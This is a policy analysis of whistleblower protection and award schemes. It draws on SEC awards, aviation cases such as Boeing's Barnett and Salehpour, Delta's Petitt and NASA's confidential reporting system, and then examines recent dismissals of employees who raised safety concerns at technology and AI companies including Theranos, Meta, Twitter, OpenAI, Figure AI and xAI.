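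The evidence suggests that many insiders still try the company first. In several annual reports before 2022, the SEC said that roughly four in five award winners who were employees had raised the problem internally or knew that their supervisors were aware of it. Beri and Baker found that half of the people in their sample made their first report inside the organisation, and more than 80% made their last report outside it.

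These figures cover people whose reports succeeded or became famous, so they leave out an employee who sent the SEC a poor tip and never told a manager. To show the effect of rewards, a study would need to compare the number of internal reports at similar companies with and without rewards. Companies rarely publish those numbers.

Companies could lose money if employees made fewer internal reports. In a 2020 article, Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch analysed nearly two million reports to the internal hotlines of more than a thousand American companies. Companies whose employees used the hotlines more went on to face fewer lawsuits and pay less to settle them. The reports may not have caused the difference, because active hotlines may be a sign of good management.

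Dodd-Frank's protection probably does more than its awards to draw employees away from internal channels, because it currently excludes those who tell only a manager. Grassley and Warren's bill would extend protection to internal reports. The AI whistleblower bill already covers internal reports, so it would remove this reason to bypass the company.

### Could awards work for AI?

The SEC can pay whistleblowers large awards because they receive between 10% and 30% of the penalties, and companies that commit fraud pay large penalties. Many of the dangers that worry AI employees break no law and so bring no penalty. Under an SEC-style programme, a researcher who warned officials about a dangerous but lawful model would therefore receive no award.

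Existing AI laws would help only slightly. California's SB 53 sets a maximum civil penalty of $1 million per violation. The state pays no awards, but if it did at the SEC's maximum rate of 30%, a whistleblower could earn at most $300,000 from one violation, a little over six months' pay for the median Anthropic engineer. A single violation would not meet the SEC's threshold for an award, which requires sanctions of more than $1 million.

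Fines under the EU's AI Act can be far larger. Providers of general-purpose models can be fined up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $5 billion, the maximum would be $150 million, and a whistleblower award of 10–30% of that fine would be $15 million to $45 million. The AI Office also has specialist staff and an anonymous reporting tool, but the EU's whistleblower directive does not provide for awards.

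The United States could use public money or a levy on AI companies to pay for warnings about dangers that break no law. The State Department already uses public money to pay for information about terrorism, through its Rewards for Justice programme. But while the SEC can judge what a tip was worth by the size of the penalty, officials assessing a warning about a model that has not yet hurt anyone would have to estimate how likely the harm was and how much the warning reduced the risk. Employees would have a reason to exaggerate, and officials might find it hard to tell a false alarm from a disaster that the warning had prevented.

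Reducing what people lose by reporting would be simpler. A public fund could pay the salary of any AI worker whose retaliation complaint passed OSHA's first screening, for up to a year or until the case ended. If ten AI workers a year qualified, each earning $557,000, the median for an Anthropic engineer, the fund would cost at most about $5.6 million a year. Some of the money would go to people whose employers had dismissed them for good reasons. But nobody would earn more by exaggerating a danger, and evidence from unemployment benefits suggests that more people would speak up.

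Awards also need an agency that can use the information. SEC staff can check a tip about false revenue against bank records and audited accounts, and can compel witnesses to testify. To check a tip about a jailbroken model, an agency would have to reproduce the attack, which takes access to the model and unusual skills. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has some of those skills but little power to act on a tip. Beri and Baker recommend an AI whistleblower office that would pay awards similar to the SEC's, accept anonymous tips and advise people who are unsure whether to report. They stress that the office would need enough staff to process the tips, because people stop sending tips to an office that does nothing with them.

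For now, awards are most practical where AI companies can already face large penalties. The SEC will pay for a tip that an AI company lied to its investors about a safety test, even if the company is private. Awards could also work for violations of export controls on advanced chips, since smugglers are hard to catch and the Commerce Department can already impose substantial fines. Beri and Baker suggest an award programme for such cases, and the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a Senate bill introduced in 2025, would create one.

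## What protection has achieved in aviation

Airline workers who report danger receive no share of any fine, so aviation shows what protection achieves without financial rewards. The AI whistleblower bill would also use a procedure that Congress wrote for aviation. Aviation workers have reported real hazards, and the regulator has sometimes made companies fix them, but the law has done much less for the workers who reported them.

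### From airlines to manufacturers

On 5 April 2000, Congress enacted AIR21, which renewed the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) funding and gave aviation workers federal whistleblower protection. Nuclear workers had had such protection since 1978 and truck drivers since 1982, but until then an airline mechanic who reported a cracked part had no comparable right. FAA inspectors can't watch every repair, so they depend on people inside the industry to report problems. When the Labor Department issued its AIR21 procedures in 2002, it called protecting whistleblowers important to the FAA's safety programme.

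The department also decided that it would not ordinarily argue airline workers' cases before a judge, although it did so for truck drivers with strong complaints. It thought this was unlikely to discourage complaints. In practice, an airline worker has to find a lawyer even after OSHA has ruled in their favour.

AIR21 originally covered employees of airlines, and of contractors and subcontractors that did safety-sensitive work for airlines. It did not mention manufacturers, so someone who built aircraft at Boeing had to argue that Boeing was an airline's contractor.

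Congress closed this gap after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. A Lion Air flight crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019, killing 157. In both, flight control software called MCAS relied on a faulty sensor and repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 extended whistleblower protection to the employees, contractors and suppliers of aircraft manufacturers.

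The Labor Department has been slow to update its regulations to match the statute. In June 2026 the definitions in the Code of Federal Regulations still named only airlines and their contractors. The statute overrides the regulation, but a Boeing engineer who read only the regulation might conclude that they had no protection.

### Seven whistleblowers and the Senate

In December 2021 the Senate Commerce Committee's Democratic staff published the *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report*, which contained the accounts of seven named whistleblowers. Three had worked at Boeing, three at the FAA and one at the engine maker GE Aviation. According to the report, five of them had given information that shaped the 2020 law.

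Their accounts commonly describe engineers warning managers who were under pressure to deliver on time, and an FAA with too few people to check the work itself. Curtis Ewbank, a former Boeing engineer, said that MCAS was not properly scrutinized because Boeing took a "slice and dice" approach to certifying the 737 MAX. Richard Kucera said GE had made him responsible both for preparing engines to pass certain tests and for conducting those tests on the FAA's behalf.

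Kucera could be in that position because the FAA delegates much of its certification work to manufacturers' employees. The agency's Seattle office had 25 engineers and project managers to oversee about 1,500 Boeing engineers who acted on its behalf.

The 787's battery is the report's clearest example of a warning that proved right. An FAA engineer told the agency's managers that the aircraft's lithium-ion battery had no fireproof enclosure and could cause a catastrophic fire. The managers overruled the engineer, and the FAA certified the aircraft. After batteries caught fire in 2013, the FAA grounded the 787 and let it fly again only with changes that included a steel box around the battery, vented to the outside. G. Michael Collins, another FAA engineer, told the committee that his colleague had originally proposed such a box.

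The committee's staff chose these seven people and did not count the warnings that managers heeded or that turned out to be wrong, so their report can't show how often the industry ignores its engineers. Its account of the staff shortage is stronger, because the Transportation Department's inspector general had found the same thing.

One of the seven, the Boeing engineer Martin Bickeboeller, had warned that suppliers to the 787 programme were not meeting requirements. He told the committee that neither Boeing nor the FAA had adequately dealt with his warnings. Gates recounts in *Whistleblower report* that faulty wings and fuselage sections from suppliers forced assemblers in Everett, Washington, to pull 787s apart and repair them.

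### John Barnett

John Barnett worked for Boeing for 32 years and became a quality manager at its 787 factory in South Carolina in 2010. His version of events comes from his own pleading, and no judge had tested it when he died. Barnett (2024), in *First Amended Complaint*, alleged that:

- in 2014 he found titanium slivers up to three inches long on wiring and electrical boxes, and a manager said cleaning them up would cost too much;
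- in 2016, 75 of 300 emergency oxygen bottles failed in a test, and managers took him off the investigation;
- workers took parts from one aircraft and fitted them to another without recording it, and managers closed the files on lost defective parts without looking for them.

He said Boeing responded by cutting his performance rating, moving him away from his team and blocking his transfers to other jobs. On 13 January 2017 he learned that his name was one of 49 in an email titled "Quality Managers to get rid of". He filed an AIR21 complaint three days later. He retired on 1 March because of stress, at least ten years earlier than he had planned.

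OSHA then took almost four years to finish an investigation that was due in 60 days. According to WeMoral's *John Barnett*, the agency found in November 2020 that it had no reasonable cause to believe Boeing had broken the law. Barnett objected and took the case to an administrative law judge. AIR21 does not let complainants move their cases to federal court, so he had to stay in the Labor Department's process even when the department missed its deadlines.

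Accounts differ on whether Barnett had a hearing date. WeMoral says his hearing was set for June 2024, while Whistleblower Network News says that nobody had scheduled one in seven years. *For Advocates, Boeing Whistleblower Death Highlights Concerns with Retaliation* (Coghe, 2024) reports that he died on 9 March 2024. He had been giving a deposition, which is sworn testimony before a hearing, and AVweb's *Boeing Reaches $50K Deal in Whistleblower Case* says he died by suicide.

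His family sued Boeing for wrongful death a year later. The company settled in under two months for at least $50,000 and denied that its actions had contributed to his death. Revill noted in the magazine *Flying* that the court papers did not disclose the terms, so the full amount may be higher.

More than three years before OSHA ruled on Barnett's retaliation complaint, the FAA confirmed part of what he had reported. Its review in early 2017 found that the factory had lost track of at least 53 defective parts, and it ordered Boeing to correct the problem. Boeing also acknowledged that some oxygen bottles had not worked properly, but said none of them had gone onto an aircraft. OSHA's later finding against Barnett doesn't contradict this, because OSHA decided only whether Boeing had retaliated.

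### Sam Salehpour

Sam Salehpour, a Boeing quality engineer, told the FAA in January 2024 that workers used excessive force to make sections of the 787's fuselage fit together, and that this could cause cracks over years of flying. The FAA investigated, and in April he testified to a Senate panel.

He said Boeing had punished him by moving him to another aircraft. He described in Fortune (2024) how his boss stopped inviting him to team meetings and then offered him a "new job" on the 777. "They do it pretty stealthily," he said. A transfer like this is harder to challenge than a dismissal, because the worker keeps a salary and the employer can call it routine.

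Fortune (2024) also reported his claim that 98.7% of 29 inspected aircraft had gaps larger than the specification allowed. The percentage probably refers to individual measurements, since 28 of 29 aircraft would be 96.6% and all 29 would be 100%. According to Fortune, Boeing replied that its process left gaps of no more than 0.005 inches 99% of the time, and that the 787's carbon-composite skin hardly suffers from the fatigue that weakens aluminium. Boeing also said it had tested the airframe far beyond a normal service life without finding any fatigue.

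The FAA was well placed to judge between them because it had a written specification for the gaps, access to the factory and its records, and experience with the same problem. Michigan Public (2024) reported that the agency had halted 787 deliveries in 2021 over similar gaps, then approved Boeing's plan to change its production and quality checks. That first halt lasted nearly a year, and the FAA also took away Boeing's authority to certify finished 787s as safe to fly.

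But the public still couldn't find out whether Salehpour was right. His lawyer, Debra Katz, said an FAA investigator told her in December 2024 that the report was finished, and she understood from the conversation that the agency had substantiated many of his concerns. AirlineGeeks' *Lawyer Calls on FAA to Release Report on Boeing 787* quotes the letter she wrote six months later, when the FAA had still not published the report. The word "substantiated" is hers, and she represents Salehpour.

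The effect of his disclosures is also hard to judge, because the FAA had acted on the gaps three years earlier. In July 2026, the FAA allowed Boeing to resume certifying all of its new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, which it said followed eight months of data showing consistent production quality (FAA, 2026). Less than four months later, the agency ordered inspections of 787s because records of some production checks were missing, which raised the risk that lightning could ignite a fuel tank (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Orders 787 Inspections Over Missing Boeing Records*). Salehpour did not describe this defect, but missing records were central to Barnett's complaints.

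The FAA's strongest sanction against Boeing is stopping deliveries, because airlines pay most of an aircraft's price when they receive it. Its fines are small by comparison. In 2026, Boeing paid a $3.1 million fine for a series of safety violations, according to Reuters' *Boeing paid US$3.1 million fine to FAA over widespread safety violations* (2026).

Most whistleblowers get less attention than Salehpour did. Congress created an office inside the FAA in 2012 to investigate their safety complaints and strengthened it in the 2020 law (FAA, *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Investigation Office*, 2022). The *Seattle Times* examined 728 complaints to the agency from 2020 to 2023. About 8.5% of them, or roughly 60, led to findings of violations, and the FAA dismissed nearly 40% before gathering any facts, according to Flying's *Report Finds FAA Ignores Many Whistleblower Complaints*.

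The FAA disputes parts of that investigation and says it looks into more complaints than the newspaper claimed. Some of the dismissed complaints repeated allegations already under FAA investigation. The Transportation Department's inspector general has opened an audit of how the FAA oversees manufacturers and suppliers, according to Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026).

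### A pilot who won

In January 2016, Karlene Petitt, a Delta Air Lines pilot, gave two senior executives a 43-page report in which she criticised how the airline handled pilot fatigue, training, training records and safety management. In March, Delta stopped her from flying and sent her for a psychiatric evaluation under a clause in the pilots' contract.

The Columbian describes an email showing that one of those executives, Jim Graham, had suggested using the clause the previous November, six days after she first criticised Delta's safety culture. A psychiatrist whom Delta paid $74,000 diagnosed her with bipolar disorder. He later testified that he reached this diagnosis partly because of her accomplishments, which included several books and degrees while she raised three children. Nine doctors at the Mayo Clinic found no disorder, a neutral doctor agreed with them, and Petitt returned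 to flying in 2017.

She had filed her AIR21 complaint in June 2016. OSHA dismissed it two years later for lack of evidence, and she asked for a hearing. In December 2020 the judge ruled that Delta had used the evaluation to punish her. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Decision and Order Granting Relief* (2020) required Delta to:

- pay her at least as much as its best-paid first officer from then on;
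- restore the holiday she had used to avoid going on disability leave, or pay her $52,522.03 for it;
- pay $500,000 for distress and damage to her reputation, when earlier awards of this kind under AIR21 had ranged from $3,000 to $100,000;
- pay her legal costs;
- send the decision to all its pilots and flight operations managers.

Delta appealed. In March 2022 the Administrative Review Board upheld the finding of retaliation and the back pay, but it set aside the higher wage and the $500,000 for distress and sent both questions back to the judge. According to a U.S. Department of Labor summary, the board found that the higher wage would leave her better off than before the retaliation, and that she had not produced enough evidence of severe distress to support the $500,000.

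The U.S. Department of Labor's *Order Granting Complainant's Motion to Direct Respondent to Publish and Post* (2022) gave Delta 30 days to send its pilots the decision in a whistleblower case against the airline. Delta had not challenged an earlier order to do this, but it had not complied either. The judge had reasoned that AIR21 can deter retaliation only if people in aviation know that a worker can win. This remedy would be useful in AI too, since the few researchers who know about a colleague's dismissal may never hear how the case ended. The AI whistleblower bill allows "any other appropriate remedy," which looks broad enough to include this one.

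The two sides settled, and the judge approved the agreement on 21 October 2022, eTurboNews reported. The Columbian says Delta had to pay $500,000 plus years of legal fees, while Flying says only that the sum was "believed to be" $500,000. Delta called the settlement a business decision and admitted no wrongdoing.

Petitt kept her career and won a public ruling, one of the best outcomes under AIR21, but it took more than six years. None of the remedies required Delta to change anything about fatigue or training, because the judge was deciding only whether it had retaliated. Delta disciplined nobody. Graham went on to run one of its subsidiaries, and the other executive, Steve Dickson, became head of the FAA in 2019. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Releases Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021) shows that Senator Maria Cantwell addressed her letter to him when she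 sent the seven whistleblowers' accounts to the agency in 2021.

In a more recent case, *Jones v. Exclusive Jets*, a pilot wrote defects in the maintenance logbooks of the planes he flew. Some of those entries grounded the aircraft without his having to persuade a manager or a regulator that the defects mattered. The company dismissed him, and OSHA rejected his complaint. An administrative law judge then awarded him $196,005.27 in back pay plus interest, and the board upheld the decision in part in December 2024, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Administrative Review Board Decisions*.

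### Confidential reports to NASA

The aviation industry also has a way to learn about hazards that does not depend on anyone winning a case. In December 1974, a TWA jet approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake at the same place. The crew told United, which warned its own pilots but not those at other airlines.

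The FAA set up a national reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the FAA handed the programme to NASA, which has no power to punish them. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and others now report errors and hazards to NASA through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Analysts, many of them retired pilots and controllers, read each report and may phone the person who sent it. They then remove anything that identifies that person and add many of the reports to a public database. If a hazard looks urgent, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it.

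FAA rules bar the agency from using these reports to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents and crimes. Reporters also get limited immunity if the FAA learns of their mistake some other way. The agency may still record a violation, but it will not fine them or suspend their licence if they:

- broke the rule by accident and had the skills and qualifications for the job;
- committed no crime and caused no accident;
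- had no other violation on record in the previous five years;
- sent the report within ten days.

A pilot who drifts off an assigned altitude therefore has a selfish reason to report it to NASA that week. NASA has received more than two million reports since 1976 and now gets roughly 100,000 a year. That is about 1,500 reports for every AIR21 complaint that OSHA docketed in fiscal 2023.

| | Report to NASA | AIR21 complaint |
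|---|---|---|
| What prompts it | A mistake or a hazard | Punishment for an earlier report |
| Who learns the person's name | NASA's analysts, who then remove it | OSHA and the employer |
| What the person can gain | Relief from an FAA penalty | Job, back pay and damages |
| What it costs the person | A few minutes | Often years, and usually a lawyer |
| Recent volume | Roughly 100,000 a year | 64 in fiscal 2023 |

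The two counts measure different things. Three people on the same flight may each send NASA a report about one missed instruction, while Barnett's single complaint covered years of alleged defects. The low number of AIR21 complaints doesn't show that retaliation is rare, because staff may be too frightened to file them. Similarly, a rise in reports to NASA could mean that flying has become more dangerous or that crews trust the system more.

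NASA's system would not have protected Petitt or Barnett from their employers. Its immunity applies to FAA penalties, and both were accusing managers, not admitting their own mistakes. The system works best for honest errors that nobody wants to hide once the threat of punishment is gone. A worker who reports a company for knowingly shipping a defective part still needs a law against retaliation.

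### Which of these conditions AI lacks

In aviation, the disclosures that led to action reached an agency that could inspect the product and stop its use. The FAA could count the missing parts in the factory where Barnett worked, and it had already stopped 787 deliveries over gaps like those Salehpour described. In the United States, no agency has comparable powers over AI models, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation can test one only if the company cooperates. The EU's AI Office comes closer, because the AI Act lets it demand information, evaluate general-purpose models and restrict or withdraw them.

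An inspector also needs a standard to check the product against. Boeing must record every part and every defect on a 787, and engineers have agreed how wide a gap between parts may be. There is no such agreement on how often a model's safeguards may fail before it is unsafe to release. The frameworks California requires from large developers help a little, but each company writes its own. Until there are common standards, an official who receives a worrying test result may have no basis for calling it a violation, even if the tester is right.

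These powers are not enough if the agency doesn't use them. The FAA certified the 787's battery despite a warning from its own engineer, and it had 25 people overseeing 1,500 Boeing engineers. A new AI regulator would also be tempted to let companies' staff do its testing, because they know the models best and it could rarely match their pay.

A confidential reporting system would be cheaper and quicker to create than a regulator, but AI would need a different version. Pilots report to NASA partly to protect their licences, which AI researchers do not have. Researchers fear dismissal and lawsuits over confidential information, so Congress would have to protect them from both when they report. Hiding their identities would also be harder, because only a handful of people may have run a particular test on an unreleased model, whereas thousands of crews fly the same type of aircraft. The body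 that received the reports could limit publication to problems that staff at several labs had described, and pass the rest privately to officials able to act on them.

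## What has happened to whistleblowers at technology and AI companies

People who report dangers at technology companies rarely have an agency like the FAA to turn to. Most of the well-known whistleblowers went to journalists, to Congress or to a regulator responsible for only part of the problem. In the table, "alleged" marks one side's account that no court has tested.

| Person and company | What they reported | To whom | Law on retaliation | What happened to them | What changed |
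|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tyler Shultz, Theranos | Unreliable blood tests | Chief executive, a state regulator, a journalist | None used | Resigned in 2014; company lawyers then pursued him | Regulators closed the laboratory; juries convicted two executives |
| Frances Haugen, Facebook | Internal research on harm to users | SEC, Congress, press | Dodd-Frank, for reports to the SEC | Resigned in 2021; Facebook did not sue | Facebook paused an Instagram for children |
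| Peiter Zatko, Twitter | Weak security | Managers, then federal agencies and Congress | Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank | Fired in 2022; settled for $7.75 million | No known penalty |
| Attaullah Baig, WhatsApp | Weak security | Managers, chief executive, SEC | Sarbanes-Oxley | Fired in 2025; retaliation alleged; judge dismissed an earlier version of his suit | Nothing known |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, OpenAI | Weak security | Colleagues and board members | None used | Fired in 2024; retaliation alleged | Nothing known |
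| Robert Gruendel, Figure AI | Dangerous robots | Executives | California law | Fired in 2025; retaliation alleged; suit pending | Nothing known |
| Devin Kim, xAI | Weak safeguards on a chatbot | Supervisors | California law | Fired in 2025; retaliation alleged; suit pending | Nothing known |
| Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI | Objections to a product launch | Colleagues | None used | Fired in 2026; she disputes the reason | Nothing known |
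| Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, OpenAI | Not public | Allegedly an outside organisation | None used | Fired in 2026; they deny misconduct | Nothing known |

### Theranos

Theranos was a private company that claimed to run many blood tests on a few drops of blood. In 2014 Tyler Shultz, a young employee, wrote under a false name to New York's health department about how the company checked the accuracy of its tests. An official replied that the practice he described would be a form of cheating. Shultz also took his doubts to the chief executive, Elizabeth Holmes. Her deputy, Ramesh Balwani, sent an insulting reply, and Shultz resigned.

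Shultz later became a source for John Carreyrou of the *Wall Street Journal*, who published his first article on Theranos in October 2015. The company's lawyers accused Shultz of leaking trade secrets and pressed him to sign a statement, which he refused to do. Theranos never sued him, but his parents spent more than $400,000 on lawyers.

His former colleague Erika Cheung wrote to the federal agency that certifies clinical laboratories. Its inspectors found serious deficiencies, and in 2016 the agency revoked the laboratory's certificate. In 2022 juries convicted Holmes and Balwani of fraud.

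Retaliation law played almost no part in the Theranos case. Shultz had already resigned and needed money for his legal defense, which few people in their twenties can raise. The federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets to officials dates from 2016, too late for him, and it would not have covered what he told a journalist. Cheung's letter worked because the agency that received it could inspect the laboratory and close it.

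### Facebook and Twitter

Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, copied tens of thousands of pages of internal documents before she left in May 2021. She gave them to the *Wall Street Journal*, and her lawyers filed complaints with the SEC alleging that the company had misled investors. Facebook's researchers wrote on one slide that Instagram worsened body image problems for one in three teenage girls.

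Press coverage of Haugen's documents led Facebook to pause its plan for a children's Instagram on 27 September 2021, about a week before she revealed her name on television. In 2023, dozens of states sued Meta, as the company is now called, over harm to young users. Law360's *Meta Loses 'Hail Mary' Sanctions Bid On Eve Of AGs' Trial* reports that Meta asked for sanctions that would have kept a whistleblower from testifying in that litigation. The judge refused, calling the request an obvious attempt to eliminate a strong witness.

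Rule 21F-17 barred Facebook from using Haugen's confidentiality agreement to stop her from going to the SEC, but the law offered no such protection for what she gave the newspaper. A Facebook executive promised senators that the company would not retaliate against her for speaking to them, and suing her would probably have brought Facebook even worse publicity. Haugen told the *New York Times* that she could manage financially because she had bought cryptocurrency at the right time.

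Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, published a critical memoir in 2025, and Meta persuaded an arbitrator to stop her from promoting it. She has since sued, arguing that the order violates her First Amendment rights, according to Law360's *Facebook's Ex-Policy Director Sues Meta Over Gag Order*. Meta responds that she agreed to arbitrate such disputes when she accepted a $780,000 payout, according to Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*. She still testified to a Senate subcommittee while the order was in force, which shows that a whistleblower can have the right to inform officials even when barred from promoting her account to the public.

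Peiter Zatko, a well-known hacker, ran security at Twitter until the company fired him in January 2022. That July he sent complaints to the SEC, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency. He alleged that Twitter had serious security failings and had misled regulators about them. Twitter said it had fired him for poor performance and that his account was full of inaccuracies.

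Zatko had already settled a dispute over his lost pay for $7.75 million. The settlement barred him from speaking publicly about Twitter, except in government whistleblower complaints and congressional hearings. Without those exceptions, he would have had to choose between the money and the disclosure. They were probably included partly because of Rule 21F-17, although the rule requires an exception only for the SEC. No agency has announced a penalty over his allegations, even though he was senior, had good lawyers and the Senate held a hearing on his claims.

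### WhatsApp: good timing, wrong statute

The case of Attaullah Baig, who says he was head of security at WhatsApp, is the clearest recent test of Sarbanes-Oxley at a technology company. Bloomberg Government's *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing* (2025) sets out his timeline. Baig told Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of WhatsApp's owner, Meta, that he had gone to the SEC, and then told Meta that he had filed a retaliation complaint with OSHA. Meta fired him in February 2025, less than two months after the first message and a month after the second. The company cited poor performance.

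His complaint also describes two years of lowered ratings and micromanagement, according to Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the WhatsApp Whistleblower Lawsuit*. In September 2025 he moved his case to federal court.

Timing like this would normally be good evidence that his reports contributed to his firing, but the court has not reached that question. On 23 March 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler dismissed the case but left him free to try again. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader's Retaliation Lawsuit* (2026) reports that she found Baig had not adequately alleged that he reported a breach of the SEC's rules on cybersecurity disclosures. He also had not pleaded facts on the elements of securities fraud or wire fraud. According to Law360's *Baig v. Meta Platforms, Inc. et al*, the judge also found that his reports did not concern internal accounting controls.

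Much of what Baig reported seems to have concerned security rather than shareholder fraud. Daily Journal's *Former WhatsApp cybersecurity chief's whistleblower suit dismissed* (2026) describes his reports as warnings about possible violations of an FTC order. The FTC can punish a company for violating such an order, but the FTC Act does not prohibit retaliation against whistleblowers. Baig therefore had to present a security problem as shareholder fraud. Many workers lost early Sarbanes-Oxley cases on the same issue, and the 2010 amendments did not remove the difficulty.

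By the end of October 2026 he was on the fourth version of his complaint. Law360's *Meta Wants Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Suit Axed For Good* reports that Meta has asked the judge to dismiss it permanently. The company argues that he has repeated rejected theories and still has not shown that the managers responsible for the alleged retaliation knew of any protected report. Telling the chief executive may not be enough to support a retaliation claim if a manager several levels down wrote the poor review.

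So far Sarbanes-Oxley has given Baig a forum and some public attention, but no money and no ruling on why Meta fired him. The AI whistleblower bill would spare people who work on AI part of his difficulty, since they could report a breach of any federal law connected with AI without having to tie it to investors.

### Dismissals over confidential information at OpenAI

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on the OpenAI team that studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he had written a memo warning that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its models. After a security incident, he shared the memo with some board members, and the company gave him a formal warning.

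OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 for leaking. He said the leak was a document of ideas about preparing for advanced AI, which he had sent to three outside researchers after removing anything sensitive. He also said OpenAI told him it was firing him instead of giving him another warning because of a memo about the company's security that he had shared with board members. OpenAI has denied that his security concerns led to his dismissal.

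If the AI bill had been law and Aschenbrenner could prove that remark, he would have had strong evidence that the memo led to his firing. The memo concerned a security lapse, which the bill covers even if the public is not in danger. OpenAI could still have argued that board members do not "work for" the company, or that it would have fired anyone for the leak alone.

A similar dispute arose in autumn 2026, when OpenAI fired Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) quotes the company as saying the three had mishandled information "outside established company procedures". The allegations included working with an outside organisation that evaluates AI models.

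All three had been posting about AI risk. On 10 September, Balesni wrote that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. The next day, Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so. News of the dismissals broke less than three weeks later.

The researchers denied wrongdoing in an open letter on 8 October to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two other advisory bodies (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct*, 2026). They wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to work in ways that had been "an integral part of working at OpenAI". *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports that they believe the company punished them for being outspoken. OpenAI replied the day after the letter that they had committed a "significant breach of trust" and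 that the firings were unrelated to their raising safety concerns.

Neither side has published enough evidence to settle the dispute. American whistleblower laws for private employees don't protect public posts or reports to an outside evaluator. The three employees would have a better claim if they had also reported a specific danger to a manager. They would then need to know how OpenAI had treated other staff who shared similar information with evaluators. If such sharing was routine and nobody else lost a job over it, the company's explanation would look much weaker.

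Nolan concludes from the dismissals that AI labs alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. That may be changing. According to The Straits Times, the *Washington Post* reported on 30 September that the FTC had opened a broad investigation into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. Officials may now want evidence from employees that a lab misled its customers about safety. In California, section 1102.5 should protect an employee who reports such evidence to them, because deceiving customers is illegal.

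### An objection to a product launch

OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, in early January 2026, after a leave of absence. She had criticised the company's plan for an "adult mode" that would allow sexual content in ChatGPT. The company's stated reason was that she had sexually discriminated against a male employee, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report recounted in Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s "Adult Mode"*. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague* quotes her reply that the allegation "is absolutely false".

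No court has examined either account, and the order of events alone cannot show which is right. A person who objects to a product can also mistreat a colleague, and a company can use a complaint about mistreatment to punish someone for objecting to a product. The investigation file would be the most useful evidence, particularly on when the male employee complained and who knew of her objections by then.

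She might have no claim even if she could prove that her objections contributed to her dismissal. Selling sexual content to adults is generally legal, so section 1102.5 would protect her only if she had reasonable cause to think the product would break a law, for instance by producing sexual images of children. The AI bill would protect a warning about a substantial and specific danger to public health, but she would also need to show that she reasonably thought OpenAI's response inadequate. No whistleblower law protects a disagreement about policy, such as opposing a launch because she thinks it unwise.

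### Two lawsuits in California

Robert Gruendel was head of product safety at Figure AI, which makes humanoid robots. He sued the company on 21 November 2025, alleging that it fired him in September, days after his "most direct and documented safety complaints", according to Newsio's *Figure AI sued by whistleblower* (2025). He says he warned executives that the robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports that he also claims Figure rejected safety proposals because it wanted to reach the market quickly.

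Figure says that it fired him for poor performance and that his allegations are false. He says the company first told him the reason was a change in business direction, and that it had given him a raise and strong reviews less than a year before firing him. If the documents support his account, the changed explanation will help him, because judges and juries often treat such a change as a sign that an employer is hiding its real reason.

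Gruendel may find it easier than most AI workers to identify a law that protects him. California bars employers from punishing staff who complain about unsafe working conditions, and a robot that can break a skull endangers the engineers who test it. Workplace safety law does not cover a tester's report that a chatbot can help someone attack a power grid, because the danger is to strangers rather than staff.

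He also alleges that the company showed investors a safety plan and cut it back after they had invested. The company had raised funds at a $39 billion valuation two months before the suit (Ngo, 2025, *Engineer says he was fired*). If he had taken that allegation to the SEC in writing before his dismissal, he might also have had a claim under Dodd-Frank. No ruling on the merits had been reported by early December 2026.

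Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued the company, alleging that it fired him for raising safety concerns about its chatbot, Grok. *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*, a law firm's summary, describes him as one of the first members of the team that refines xAI's models after their initial training. Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports his claim that he repeatedly told supervisors xAI was neglecting safety. He says the company fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present his concerns to its leaders.

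According to Leodex's *xAI Engineer Sues Elon Musk Over Grok Safety Warnings and Wrongful Termination*, Kim alleges that Grok lacked safeguards against misinformation, bias and content that could help bioterrorists. He wants his forfeited equity back, along with compensatory and punitive damages. He now runs an AI safety think tank (Claims Journal, *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns*, 2026), which probably pays less than an AI lab.

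Months after his dismissal, people used Grok to create fake nude images of others, causing an international outcry. This makes his general warning look more credible, but it does not prove that he had identified this problem or that xAI fired him for doing so. His lawyers will also have to name laws he reasonably believed xAI was breaking. They cannot rely on SB 53's protection for reports of catastrophic danger, because it only took effect in January 2026.

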